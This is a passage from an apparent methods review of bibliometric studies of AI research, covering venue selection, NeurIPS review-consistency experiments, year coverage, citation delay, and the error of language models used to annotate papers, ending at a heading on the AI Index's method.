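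These comparisons don't prove that a famous venue brings a paper extra citations. AAAI may have received better submissions than ECAI, and so accepted better papers even at equal rejection rates. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare papers of equal quality at different venues. Without that comparison, a gap in citations between venues may not reflect a gap in quality.

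### A clear boundary around AI

Khanbayov and Kurban avoided keyword searches because they return peripheral papers. A definition of AI can also miss relevant papers. The one the AI Index used in 2021 captured only a quarter of the papers at AAAI in 2020. A list of venues avoids both problems and is easy to check, because readers can count the papers in the proceedings themselves, whereas few could reconstruct how a database decided which papers were about AI.

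Selecting papers by venue can still exclude central work. Ahmed and Wahed set out to measure the effects of deep learning, but their ten prestigious AI conferences do not include ICLR, which is one of the most prestigious and the leading conference devoted to deep learning. Their reasons for leaving out conferences were sound. ICLR first met in 2013, and their statistical method needed at least six years of data from before 2012. They also dropped NAACL, a language conference, for lack of early data.

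The clear boundary therefore makes a study easier to repeat without making it more representative.

### How the lists of venues are made

Researchers who want to avoid choosing venues themselves usually borrow a list. The compilers of these lists work in different ways:

| List | How its compilers choose | Includes journals? |
|---|---|---|
| CORE conference ranking | A committee weighs citations, acceptance rates and the organisers' research records | No |
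| China Computer Federation (CCF) | The federation judges quality within ten subfields | Yes |
| CSRankings | Its curator draws on surveys and consults leading computer scientists | No |
| Google Scholar's h5-index | A formula applied to citations of papers from the last five years | Yes |

Li, Rong and colleagues (2018), in *The impact of conference ranking systems in computer science*, describe CORE and the CCF list and compare them over 521 conferences. CORE, which began in 2006, grades conferences A\*, A, B or C. The CCF list followed a few years later with three grades, A to C. CORE gave an A\* to 30 of the 32 conferences that the CCF graded A. But CORE gave an A\* to 54 conferences in total, of which the CCF graded 17 as B and two as C, and left out five. A study of "top conferences" could therefore have covered 32 venues or 54, depending on which list the researcher used. Both associations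 have since revised their lists, so these numbers do not describe the current editions.

The CSRankings list is meant to be much shorter. Ahmed and Wahed explain that its curator follows the subject groups of the Association for Computing Machinery and includes only the very top conferences in each area. The conferences must be roughly equal in number of submissions, selectivity and impact, so that nobody has an incentive to aim for an easier one. That rule suits a website that ranks university departments, but it makes the list less suitable as a sample of AI research because it deliberately excludes less selective conferences.

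The h5-index is calculated from citation counts, without a committee. It is the largest number h such that h of a venue's papers from the last five years have at least h citations each. The index favours large venues because it can never exceed the number of papers a venue published. A venue that published 60 papers in five years cannot score above 60, even if each has a thousand citations. A list based on the index can also include venues that other lists leave out. The ten vision venues that Septiandri and colleagues took from Google Scholar include the CVPR workshops, although many conference studies routinely exclude workshops.

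A list of leading conferences can change where researchers publish. Li, Rong and colleagues observed that, after the CCF list appeared, Chinese researchers seemed to put more effort into the conferences on it and to neglect others to some degree. A rise in Chinese papers at listed conferences may therefore be partly work that would previously have gone elsewhere, and an analyst who studies only those conferences will mistake this shift for growth.

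Researchers could find out how much their list of conferences matters by repeating the analysis with a different list. Ahmed and Wahed repeated their tests with three university rankings because they recognised that the definition of an elite university might affect the result. They did not describe a similar test with a different set of AI conferences, although that choice could also affect the result.

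### Quality control by peer review

Khanbayov and Kurban also justify their five conferences as a source of "high-quality, peer-reviewed research". Two experiments at NeurIPS show how reliably acceptance indicates quality.

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, the programme chairs in 2014, describe the earlier experiment in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They had two separate committees review about 170 of that year's 1,678 submissions. They assigned reviewers to the committees at random but divided the area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, by hand so that both committees had the necessary expertise. The conference accepted a paper if either committee wanted it.

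Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report a larger version of the experiment from 2021, when NeurIPS received 9,122 submissions. They duplicated a random 10% of the submissions and assigned the two copies of each to different reviewers and area chairs, who did not know about the duplication. They analysed the 882 papers that were still under consideration when authors received their first reviews.

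| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the analysis | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

If NeurIPS had rerun its review with different people, about half of the list of accepted papers would have changed. The process did not become noticeably more arbitrary as the conference grew, though the 2014 sample is too small to rule out a modest change.

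The committees still did much better than chance. In 2021 both accepted 99 papers, about twice the 45 expected from random decisions. They split over 203, and neither accepted the other 580, including 118 that the authors withdrew after seeing their reviews. Many of the splits concerned borderline papers. When Beygelzimer and colleagues discounted decisions that an area chair had marked as able to go either way, disagreement fell from 23% to 16%. Reviewers can evidently recognise many weak papers, but they are unreliable near the acceptance threshold.

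A stricter threshold would not give a better sample. NeurIPS picks a few accepted papers for talks or short "spotlight" presentations. In 2021, the two committees chose 29 and 25 papers for these honours, and only three papers were on both lists. A researcher who studied only the honoured papers would mostly be studying the tastes of particular committees.

Careless reviewing is probably not the whole explanation. In a survey of authors the same year, co-authors who ranked their joint papers disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time. If co-authors disagree this often about their own work, there may be no single order of merit for reviewers to find.

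These results weaken the claim that work outside the leading conferences is worse. About 6,400 papers that reached the review stage in 2021 were not accepted. At the experiment's rate of 14.9%, another committee would have accepted more than 900 of them. Some will have been accepted later by another leading conference, so a sampling frame that covers several conferences over several years includes some of the papers that any single conference rejects by chance.

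This kind of noise harms a bibliometric study less than it harms an individual author. If luck determines which papers of similar quality are accepted, companies and universities should benefit about equally, and a second round of reviewing would produce much the same totals for each. A preference shared by reviewers would do more damage. If most reviewers at a conference favour large experiments or fashionable topics, both committees will too. The conference will then consistently under-represent other work, and an experiment that measures only disagreement between the committees will not detect it.

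### Which claims the defence supports

These arguments best support claims about access and prestige. If large companies publish a growing share of papers at the conferences that universities value when they hire and promote, that matters whatever happens elsewhere, and counting every paper at those conferences is the right way to measure it. Claims about influence over the whole field need more evidence, which a researcher could provide by adding leading journals or by checking that the result holds for a different list of venues.

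None of the arguments supports an estimate for AI research as a whole, such as the proportion of AI papers that companies write. Citations and acceptance rates show that a venue is prestigious, but not who publishes elsewhere or what they work on.

The argument for studying only leading conferences is weakest when the claim is that AI researchers neglect a subject. Septiandri and colleagues were looking for research on responsible AI, but their lists of ten highly ranked venues in six areas did not include FAccT or AIES, the two main conferences on the subject, so they added the 950 papers from those conferences separately. If they had used only the highly ranked venues, they would have underestimated how much work on responsible AI existed.

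## Which years are covered and what that changes

The growth a study reports depends on the years it covers, because the leading AI conferences have grown quickly and are held on irregular schedules. Moving the first year from 2014 to 2015, for example, can turn a tenfold rise into a sixfold one.

### Growth and pooled averages

*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* counts the main-track papers at five conferences year by year:

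| Year | AAAI | ICLR | ICML | IJCAI | NeurIPS | Total | Share of all 11 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 447 | 38 | 310 | – | 411 | 1,206 | 2.1% |
| 2015 | 651 | 31 | 270 | 569 | 403 | 1,924 | 3.4% |
| 2016 | 676 | 80 | 322 | 647 | 569 | 2,294 | 4.0% |
| 2017 | 645 | 245 | 434 | 664 | 679 | 2,667 | 4.7% |
| 2018 | 935 | 337 | 621 | 718 | 1,009 | 3,620 | 6.4% |
| 2019 | 1,146 | 502 | 773 | 846 | 1,428 | 4,695 | 8.3% |
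| 2020 | 1,607 | 687 | 1,084 | 645 | 1,898 | 5,921 | 10.4% |
| 2021 | 1,654 | 859 | 1,183 | 586 | 2,334 | 6,616 | 11.6% |
| 2022 | 1,319 | 1,094 | 1,233 | 678 | 2,671 | 6,995 | 12.3% |
| 2023 | 1,578 | 1,573 | 1,828 | 639 | 3,218 | 8,836 | 15.6% |
| 2024 | 2,331 | 2,260 | 2,610 | 790 | 4,035 | 12,026 | 21.2% |

The conferences published more papers in 2024 than in the first five years combined, and 49% of the 56,800 papers come from the last three years.

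A researcher can compute a single figure for the whole period in two ways. Let nₜ be the number of papers in year t, pₜ the share of those papers with some property, and T the number of years.

Pooled average = Σ nₜpₜ ÷ Σ nₜ

Average of the yearly values = Σ pₜ ÷ T

Pooling gives every paper the same weight, so 2024 counts ten times as much as 2014. For example, if the share of papers with the property rose by five points a year, from 10% in 2014 to 60% in 2024, the average of the yearly values would be 35%, but the pooled average would be 44%, about the level of 2021. If the share instead fell from 60% to 10%, the yearly average would still be 35%, but the pooled average would be 26%.

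Both calculations are correct. The pooled average is the chance that a paper picked at random from the 11 years has the property, while the other figure describes a typical year. The pooled average mostly reflects the last few years, so it can mislead readers who take it as a description of the whole decade.

The share of purely theoretical papers depends on which years are covered. It was 10% in 2014, 15% in 2015 and 6% in 2024. Pooled over all 11 years, it was 8%, close to the 2024 figure and about half the 2015 one.

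The conferences also grew at different rates. IJCAI supplied 30% of the papers in 2015 and 7% in 2024, while ICLR went from 2% to 19%. A pooled share can therefore change even if the share at each conference stays the same. In 2015, 24% of IJCAI's papers were theoretical, which implies about 11% at the other four conferences combined. If both rates had stayed the same, IJCAI's smaller part of the total would still have lowered the share for all five from 15% to 12% by 2024, a third of the actual fall. The study also provides separate figures for each conference, which avoid this problem.

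### Conferences that skip years

IJCAI met only in odd-numbered years until 2015 and has met every year since 2016. The total for the five conferences rose by 718 papers, or 60%, between 2014 and 2015, but IJCAI accounts for 569 of those papers. The other four conferences grew by 12%. The 2015 peak in the share of theoretical papers is also largely due to IJCAI's schedule. Without IJCAI, that share would have risen from 10% to about 11%.

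Li and colleagues noticed a dip in general AI papers in 2012 and attributed it to some conferences not being held that year. The same gap affects every even-numbered year in their data up to 2014.

In computer vision, ICCV meets in odd-numbered years and ECCV in even-numbered ones. A study that includes both, as Li and colleagues' does, covers one of them every year. Azad and Banu include ICCV but not ECCV, so their count of vision papers will tend to jump in odd-numbered years. Their data run from 2014, when neither ICCV nor IJCAI met, to 2023, when both did, so a comparison of the first and last years would be between nine conferences and 11.

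New conferences pose a harder problem. A researcher who wants the same venues over a long period has to drop newcomers such as ICLR, as Ahmed and Wahed did. If ICLR is included, part of the field's apparent growth comes from adding a new venue. Between 2014 and 2024, AAAI, ICML and NeurIPS together grew 7.7-fold, against tenfold for all five conferences. Neither number measures the true growth of AI research, because some of ICLR's papers would presumably have gone to the other conferences if it had not existed.

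Databases also introduce gaps. The AI Index warned in the appendix to its 2021 report that its database had not tagged some 2020 papers with their conference, partly because of delays at dblp and changes to a publisher's website. Papers from IROS, a robotics conference, may be missing, and the database attributed about 100 papers from AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents, to a journal with the same name. The appendix also lists ICCV and NAACL as missing for 2020, but ICCV had no papers that year because it does not meet in even-numbered years.

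The AI Index found slightly fewer conference papers in 2020 than in 2019, although the five conferences in the table grew by 26% that year. Smaller conferences may have shrunk during the pandemic, but the data has known gaps, so the drop is weak evidence that they did.

A partial final year can also look like a decline. Li and colleagues' data stop in mid-2024, before that year's NeurIPS in December. They report that the numbers of papers and authors peaked in 2023, and suggest that the technology had matured. But the full-year count for the five conferences rose by 36% in 2024.

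### Citation delay

Papers need time to attract citations, so recent papers have fewer than older ones of the same quality. Li and colleagues found that citation counts fell for papers published after 2020. They suggest that the pandemic hindered academic exchange and that the newer papers had not had time to be cited. The second explanation would produce a fall in any dataset that includes recent papers, even without a pandemic.

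Citation delay can also hide differences between groups. In *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications*, Färber and Tampakis (2023) compared papers by companies and universities in a version of Microsoft Academic Graph from July 2021. Company-only papers from 2015 averaged about 300 citations, compared with 21 for university-only papers. The gap shrank over the last three years of the data, as Färber and Tampakis expected, because few papers of any kind had many citations yet, so the smaller gap is not evidence that companies were losing influence. The years covered may also explain why an earlier study of papers from 2004 to 2016 found no citation advantage for companies.

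Measures of citation speed have a related flaw. Li and colleagues took papers with at least 25 citations, divided 25 by the number of days each paper needed to reach that number, and concluded that knowledge now spreads faster. But their data end about 18 months after January 2023, so a paper from that month is included only if it reached 25 citations in that time, whereas a paper from 2005 could take 19 years. Because recent papers that gather citations slowly are missing, the average speed would rise even if papers gathered citations at the same rate as before. Some of the acceleration may well be real, but this measure can't separate it from the effect of the missing papers.

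One remedy is a fixed citation window. The researcher counts only the citations each paper received within, say, two years of publication, and leaves out papers that are not yet two years old. This gives old and new papers the same amount of time to be cited, but it discards the newest part of a fast-growing literature. With citation data up to the end of 2024, a two-year window would exclude the papers from 2023 and 2024, which are 37% of the 56,800. It also does not correct for the growth of the field, because a paper from 2022 had many more new papers that could cite it in its first two years than a paper from 2014 had.

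The other common remedy is a percentile rank within the year of publication. *Percentile in Percentile* (2021) defines it as the share of articles from the same year with strictly fewer citations, so an article at 0.90 has more citations than 90% of that year's articles. This removes the effects of both age and growth. The ranks also settle quickly. An article's percentile after ten years correlates at 0.85 with its percentile after two years and at 0.91 with its percentile after three. These correlations are for all fields combined and could be lower in AI, where topics surge and fade quickly.

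Papers have to be compared with others from the same year. *Unbiased evaluation of ranking metrics reveals consistent performance in science and technology* (2020) points out that percentiles calculated across all years rank papers in the same order as raw citation counts. Färber and Tampakis used percentile classes, but set the thresholds using all their papers together. This stops a few very highly cited papers from dominating the result, as they intended, but doesn't correct for age. Company papers were probably newer on average, since companies' share was growing at leading conferences. If so, the method would understate how well company papers did.

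Even when percentiles compare papers from the same year, they are useful only if the papers have some citations. *How to evaluate individual researchers working in the natural and life sciences* (2013) plots percentiles for 2011 papers just for the sake of completeness, because many had so few citations that they fell into the lowest rank.

*Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) ranks NeurIPS papers from 1987 to 2024 by citation percentile within each year, then compares the readability of the most and least cited tenths. The ranking is fair across years, but the comparison pools them. The top tenth contains at least 450 papers from 2024 and fewer than ten from 1987, so the result again mostly reflects recent work.

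### What counts as a NeurIPS paper

The kinds of papers counted can differ even when the list of venues stays the same. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms* counts more than 4,500 NeurIPS papers in 2024, while the table above counts 4,035. Most of the difference is probably papers from the Datasets and Benchmarks Track, which the lower count leaves out.

For 2026, NeurIPS renamed its Datasets and Benchmarks Track the Evaluations & Datasets Track and widened its scope to include evaluation as a research subject in its own right. The new call covers the processes and tools that researchers use to test, audit and compare AI systems. Someone with a new method for auditing language models might have submitted it to the main track in 2025 but may prefer the renamed track in 2026. If many authors do this, a main-track count will show a fall in evaluation research even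 if researchers are doing as much of it as before.

Counting both tracks would avoid that error and is easy because NeurIPS (2026) publishes them in the same proceedings. But the total then includes a kind of paper that had no track of its own in earlier decades, so some of the growth reflects a wider definition. Publishing the series both with and without the newer track is safest.

The 88 papers in the 2026 journal track of NeurIPS would add less than 2% to a main track the size of 2025's, so a study of growth can ignore them. They matter more to a study that combines conferences with journals, because the same paper can have one year as a journal article and a later one as a conference presentation. An analyst who does not match titles may count it in both years.

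IJCAI also has a journal track, as well as tracks for surveys, AI for Good and human-centred AI. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* excludes all of these, which is reasonable for a study of research methods. The same exclusion would distort a study of whether AI researchers work on social problems, because it would remove the AI for Good track.

### Two distant years or a continuous series

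Some researchers compare two years and skip those between, which makes sense when people have to read the papers. If a team can read 400 papers, taking 200 from each of two years gives a 95% sampling error of about 7 percentage points in each year for a share near 50%. Spreading the 400 over 11 years gives about 36 papers a year and an error of about 16 points. For a trend that runs steadily in one direction, the two-year design measures the overall change more precisely.

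Comparing only the first and last years of a period is misleading when the trend reverses in between. At the five conferences in the table, the share of empirical papers with at least one author from industry was higher in 2024 than in 2014, but it had fallen notably from a peak between 2018 and 2021. Comparing only 2014 and 2024 would show growing industry participation but miss several years of decline.

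The result also depends on whether the chosen years were typical. The share of theoretical papers fell by four percentage points from 2014 to 2024, but by nine from 2015 to 2024. Data for every year show whether the starting year was unusual and help to date a change. Yearly figures showed that authors were already sharing more code when NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019.

Computers can now count every paper, so covering every year takes much less work. Researchers who still need people to read each paper could study three or four years instead of two, or average neighbouring years at each end of the period.

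### How far behind the newest studies are

The most current studies from 2026 have data up to 2025. *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (August 2026) covers the Brazilian Conference on Intelligent Systems from 2015 to 2025, and *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (July 2026) covers ICLR from 2017 to 2025. Others stop in 2024. The data in Li and colleagues' May 2026 study end in the middle of that year, and the count of 56,800 papers ends with that year's conferences.

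The research is even older, because NeurIPS papers are submitted seven months before the conference. A paper from December 2024 describes work that was largely complete by May 2024. In December 2026, the newest research in a study that ends with NeurIPS 2024 is therefore about two and a half years old.

This hardly matters for a history of the past decade, but it can matter a great deal for a claim about what AI researchers work on now. A study that covered papers only through 2022 would have missed almost all of the surge in language-model papers that Khanbayov and Kurban describe. The volume of work also changes quickly. The main track of NeurIPS alone accepted more papers in 2025 than all five conferences in the table combined published in 2019.

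Adding the latest year as soon as possible is also risky, because that year is often the least complete. The AI Index had gaps in 2020, the last year of its data, and Xue and colleagues' corpus appears to lack ICCV in 2025, its last year. An analyst should check that the data include every conference that met in the final year before treating a fall in that year as a trend.

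## Samples of papers read closely by people or by language models

A computer can count papers and affiliations from a database, but finding out whether a paper describes its experiments well enough for others to repeat them requires reading it. Reading is slow, so researchers have usually taken a sample. A random sample describes the typical paper at the chosen venues, with a margin of error that can be calculated, while a sample of the most-cited papers describes the influential ones. Some researchers now have a language model read every paper instead, which adds the model's mistakes to the results.

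### 400 papers, mostly drawn at random

In *State of the Art* (2018), Gundersen and Kjensmo measured how well AI papers document their experiments. They took 100 papers each from IJCAI 2013, IJCAI 2016, AAAI 2014 and AAAI 2016. They drew 350 of these at random but give no selection rule for the other 50, which came from IJCAI 2013. After they excluded theoretical papers, 325 remained.

For each paper they recorded 16 yes-or-no variables in three groups. The method group covers the stated problem, goal, research method and research question, plus pseudocode (an outline of the algorithm). The data group covers whether the authors shared their results and the data for training, validation and testing. The experiment group covers the hypothesis, prediction, code, hardware, software and settings. If M, D and E are the shares of each group that a paper documents, its scores are:

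R1D = (M + D + E) ÷ 3

R2D = (M + D) ÷ 2

R3D = M

R1D covers what another team needs to rerun the same code on the same data. R2D covers what the team needs to write new code and run it on the same data, and R3D covers what it needs to write new code and run it on new data.

The average scores were 0.24, 0.25 and 0.26, and no paper documented everything. R1D rose from 0.21 in 2013/14 to 0.27 in 2016, while the other two scores showed no significant change. Most of the rise came from IJCAI, where R1D went from 0.20 to 0.30, compared with 0.21 to 0.23 at AAAI.

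Gundersen and Kjensmo did not try to rerun any experiments, so a score of 0.24 does not mean that others could reproduce 24% of the papers. For six of the 16 variables, they required an explicit mention. For example, a paper that clearly tackled a problem but did not call it a problem scored zero on that variable. This rule made the coding faster and less subjective, but it lowered the scores. They report no measure of agreement between coders, so it is hard to tell how closely a second reader would have agreed with the first.

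For random draws of 100 and 400 papers, the sampling error comes to:

| Share of papers with the property | 95% error, 100 papers | 95% error, 400 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | ±9.8 points | ±4.9 points |
| 25% | ±8.5 points | ±4.2 points |
| 10% | ±5.9 points | ±2.9 points |

Gundersen and Kjensmo give slightly smaller margins of error, at most 8.87 points for one conference and 4.30 for all four together, because they read a sizeable part of each conference. Sampling n papers from a total of N multiplies the margin by √((N−n)/(N−1)). For 400 papers out of 1,726, this factor is 0.88, which reduces the margin from 4.9 points to 4.3. But their scores use only the 325 empirical papers, so a margin of about 4.8 points would be more accurate.

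Estimates from the full sample of 325 papers are precise enough to show that documentation was poor. They are less useful for measuring trends, because the researchers had to split the sample into 156 papers from the earlier years and 169 from 2016. For a practice followed by about half of papers, a change would have to be about 11 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance.

### The 100 most-cited papers

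For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues read the 100 most-cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 to learn what machine-learning researchers treat as desirable in their own work. They went through each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion line by line, annotating more than 3,500 sentences. They started with a few values from earlier literature, such as respect for persons, and added others as they found them.

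Performance appeared as a value in 96% of the papers, generalisation in 89%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. Only 15% tried to justify a connection to a need in society, and 98% did not mention possible harms. Birhane and colleagues note that NeurIPS later introduced required statements on broader impacts, so the 98% figure may not hold for newer papers.

Pairs of coders independently read 40% of the papers. They agreed 87% of the time on which values were present, but two people will often agree by chance that a value is absent. Kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.45, a moderate score on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was better on whether a paper mentioned societal needs (0.60) and harms (0.79). The coders also largely agreed on which values were most common, so the ranking is more reliable than the label on any one sentence.

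Birhane and colleagues deliberately chose highly cited papers. They argue that such papers "reflect and shape the values of the discipline", and that close reading calls for documents rich in information rather than a random sample. This reasoning is sound if the question is what the field rewards. They leave it to later work to establish whether the findings generalise, but their conclusion describes the discipline of machine learning as a whole.

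The most-cited papers can differ considerably from the rest of the same conferences. In Birhane and colleagues' sample, 55% of the most-cited papers from 2018/19 had an author from a company. They cite Ahmed and Wahed's figures for all papers in 2019, which were 30% at ICML and 35% at NeurIPS, or about 33% for the two combined. In a random sample of 50 papers from that population, the share would fall within 13 points of 33% about 95% of the time, but the observed gap is 22 points. Some of the gap may come from different ways of identifying companies, since Ahmed and Wahed used an automated method. Selecting papers by citations probably explains most of it, because company papers attract more citations on average, as Färber and Tampakis found.

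The two conferences published about 3,800 papers in those two years, so the 50 or so in the sample are roughly the top 1%. A most-cited sample resembles the other 99% only on properties unrelated to citations, and even writing style is weakly related to them. In *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, the most-cited tenth of NeurIPS papers were easier to read than the least-cited tenth on 12 of 15 measures, though the differences were small, at about one word per sentence. Adding more of the most-cited papers to the sample would reduce the bias slowly and remove it only once every paper was included.

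It is harder to establish whether less-cited papers emphasise performance as often. Birhane and colleagues found that simple automatic classifiers missed subtly expressed values and favoured easily spotted ones.

### A language model reads 56,800 papers

Gundersen, Kevin Coakley and two other researchers studied reproducibility again in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*. They used Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to read all 56,800 papers from their five conferences. The model classified 52,328 of them as empirical.

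Coakley and colleagues used the 400 papers from 2018 to develop the model's instructions for 20 variables. They compared the model's answers with the human ones and revised the instructions until accuracy stopped improving. For each variable, the model had to give an answer and quote the passage that supported it. They kept seven measures of documentation, as well as whether a paper was empirical and whether it had an author from industry. They dropped variables too rare to test, such as an explicit hypothesis, and three that the model could not identify reliably.

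| Share of empirical papers | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Open code | 13% | 69% |
| Open datasets | 68% | 91% |
| Both open code and open datasets | 11% | 64% |
| Neither | 29% | 4% |
| At least five of the seven measures | 8% | 43% |
| All seven measures | 0.1% | 1.7% |

The study had data for every year and venue, so it could test whether reproducibility checklists had helped. It fitted trend lines to each of the seven measures at each of the five conferences, before and after the conference introduced a checklist or similar guideline. The trend became more positive in 15 of the 35 cases, about what one would expect by chance. The exception was the description of hardware, for which the trend became more positive at all five conferences.

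At AAAI in 2014 and 2016 and IJCAI in 2016, papers written solely by academics did better than papers with industry authors on six of the seven measures. This earlier finding was right for those three meetings but did not hold for the decade. In the longer series, the industry papers were ahead more often from 2018 onwards.

Coakley and colleagues also estimate that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28% to 64%. Although the model read more than 50,000 papers, this estimate depends on an earlier attempt to replicate 22. In that attempt, six of seven papers with open code and data (86%) proved reproducible, as did five of 15 with open data only (33%). Coakley and colleagues apply these two rates to every year and all five conferences. The 95% interval for the first rate runs from about 49% to 97%, and reading more papers cannot narrow it. They acknowledge that their estimate is highly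 uncertain.

The study lists other limits. The model saw only the text of each paper, without figures or separate supplements. It recorded whether authors mentioned a link to code, but not whether the link worked or the code was complete.

### Errors that point the same way

To check the model, Coakley and colleagues drew 160 of the 56,800 papers at random and labelled them by hand. They report precision (the share of the model's "yes" answers that were right) and recall (the share of true cases it found). The numbers of papers follow from those two figures:

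| | Yes, by hand | Yes, by model | Wrongly included | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open code | 74 | 81 | 9 | 2 |
| Open datasets | 119 | 124 | 7 | 2 |
| Pseudocode | 70 | 79 | 9 | 0 |
| Hardware | 55 | 57 | 3 | 1 |
| Software versions | 14 | 18 | 5 | 1 |
| Experiment setup | 101 | 131 | 31 | 1 |
| Dataset splits | 55 | 53 | 9 | 11 |
| Industry author | 68 | 71 | 5 | 2 |

The model's accuracy ranged from about 80% to 97.5%, depending on the variable. It wrongly included 78 items and missed only 20, so for most variables it made papers look better documented than they were. It was worst on experiment setup, where it marked more than half of the papers that lacked one as having one. The exception was dataset splits (the division of data into training and testing parts), which the model often missed when authors had not used a validation set, because the instructions were too rigid.

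*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random errors, which vary unpredictably from one text to the next, from systematic errors, which push the result in a consistent direction. Annotating more papers does not remove systematic errors, and high accuracy does not rule them out. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) gives an example from a simulated drug trial with a true effect of 1.0. An annotator with random errors produced an estimate of 0.62, while a more accurate annotator who tended to miss side effects among treated patients produced 0.37.

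If the error rates are known, a researcher can correct a measured share with the Rogan–Gladen formula, which *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) applies to labels from language models:

True share = (measured share − f) ÷ (r − f)

Here r is recall, and f is the false-positive rate, the share of papers without the property that the model wrongly counts as having it. For open code, r is 72 out of 74, or 97%, and f is 9 out of 86, or 10%. The correction lowers the 2024 figure only from 69% to 67%, but it lowers the 2014 figure from 13% to 3%, because false positives matter most when the property is rare.

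The corrected 2014 figure is probably too low. On the 400 older papers, the model never made more than 14 errors of any kind about open code, so its false-positive rate there was below 5%. Correcting with that rate would put the 2014 share at about 9% or more, although the model's instructions were refined on those same papers, which will have made it look somewhat more accurate than it was. The false-positive rate may therefore vary with the age of the paper, so a single correction for all years is unreliable. Code sharing clearly rose a great deal, but the increase could be anywhere from fivefold to more than twentyfold. Labelling a random sample of papers from each year by hand would narrow that range.

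### Cheap reading, familiar venues

Machine reading has nearly removed cost as a limit on sample size. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) puts the staff time for hand-coding the 61 papers sampled for its test set at about €6,300, or about €100 per paper. At that rate, hand-coding 56,800 papers would cost nearly €6 million. Coakley and colleagues estimated that inputting the text of all 56,800 into Gemini would cost $222, with output charged separately. The coding schemes differ, but not by enough to explain the gap.

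Most researchers have used the time saved by language models to read more papers from familiar venues. Coakley and colleagues left out journals for lack of time, even though they consider the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* important. *Position* (2026), an argument for making results easier to verify, includes a similar count of code sharing at CVPR, ICCV, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. The language model used for that count also tended to overestimate slightly. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (2026) covers a single subfield, text generation. Collecting papers from dozens of publishers may now take more work than reading them.

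In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) had a model identify the AI systems used in 74,029 papers from the ACL Anthology, which includes workshops and journals as well as the main language conferences. The model was 94.6% accurate on 100 papers checked by hand. A second model agreed with it 96.7% of the time, though two models can make the same mistake. Since 2023, between 69% and 72% of papers at the three main conferences have used large language models with downloadable weights. At the two journals, large language models, whether downloadable or closed, appear in only 35% to 49% of papers, and older models such as BERT are more common. The conference figures are therefore a poor guide to the journals, even within one subfield. Dong and colleagues suggest that journals' slower publication may explain the difference.

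*Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research* (2026) applied a language model to journal articles and checked the results against 500 articles that people had labelled, more than three times as many as Coakley and colleagues used. In *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, Jiang, August and colleagues (2025) extended Birhane and colleagues' question to 226,600 papers from 86 computing venues, using only the abstracts. They detected ten values with word lists, because the lists did better than prompting a language model on at least five of the values. Papers in AI subfields emphasised performance and novelty, while those in interdisciplinary fields such as computational biology mentioned openness more and novelty less, a contrast that a sample of only AI conferences would miss.

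### A stratified sample, worked through

A well-spread sample of 400 papers can describe AI research as a whole better than a complete count of five conferences. In a stratified sample, the researcher divides the target population into groups, or strata, draws papers at random from each, and weights each group's results by its share of the population. Every paper must belong to exactly one stratum, so a paper that appeared first as a preprint and then at a conference counts only as a conference paper.

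Suppose a team wants to know how many AI papers share their code, and reads 100 from each of four strata. All the percentages here are invented:

| Stratum | Share of all AI papers | Papers read | Papers with code | Weighted contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journals | 40% | 100 | 20% | 8 points |
| Leading conferences | 10% | 100 | 70% | 7 points |
| Other conferences | 30% | 100 | 30% | 9 points |
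| Preprints only | 20% | 100 | 50% | 10 points |
| All | 100% | 400 | | 34% |

A team that read only papers from leading conferences would report 70%. Averaging all 400 papers gives 42.5%, which is still too high because leading conferences supply a quarter of the sample but only a tenth of the literature. Weighting the papers to correct for this lowers the estimate to 34%.

With W for a stratum's share of the literature, p for the share of its papers with code and n for the number read, the 95% sampling error is:

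1.96 × √(Σ W²p(1−p)/n)

With equal numbers of papers from each stratum, the error for the overall figure is 4.7 points. Reading papers in proportion to each stratum's size (160, 40, 120 and 80) would lower it slightly, to 4.4. But the team would then have only 40 papers from leading conferences, and the error for that stratum would rise from 9 points to 14, so equal numbers are better for comparing strata.

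Reweighting changes a pooled average only when the strata differ. Gundersen and Kjensmo sampled 100 papers from each conference, although by their count the conferences ranged from 213 to 551 papers, and pooled the results without weights. Weighting their R1D scores by conference size changes the average only from 0.236 to 0.244.

A language model could read thousands of papers in each stratum, but its error rate may differ between short conference papers and long journal articles, so researchers would need to check a random sample from every stratum by hand. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes methods that combine a small hand-coded sample with a large machine-coded one. One of these methods gives valid results even if the model is biased, provided the researcher knows each paper's chance of being selected for hand-coding.

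The weights can also be wrong. If journals and preprints each made up 30% of the literature in the example, the estimate would rise from 34% to 37% without any change in the papers read. To set the weights, the team would need a count of all AI papers in each kind of venue.

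## Counts of the whole field from publication databases

Researchers who want to count all AI papers usually start with a publication database instead of a list of venues, and use a program to identify which of its papers are about AI. The resulting count includes journals and smaller conferences that complete counts of selected venues leave out, and it can supply the weights for a stratified sample. Its accuracy depends on the definition of AI used in the program and on gaps and labeling errors in the database.

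### The AI Index's method

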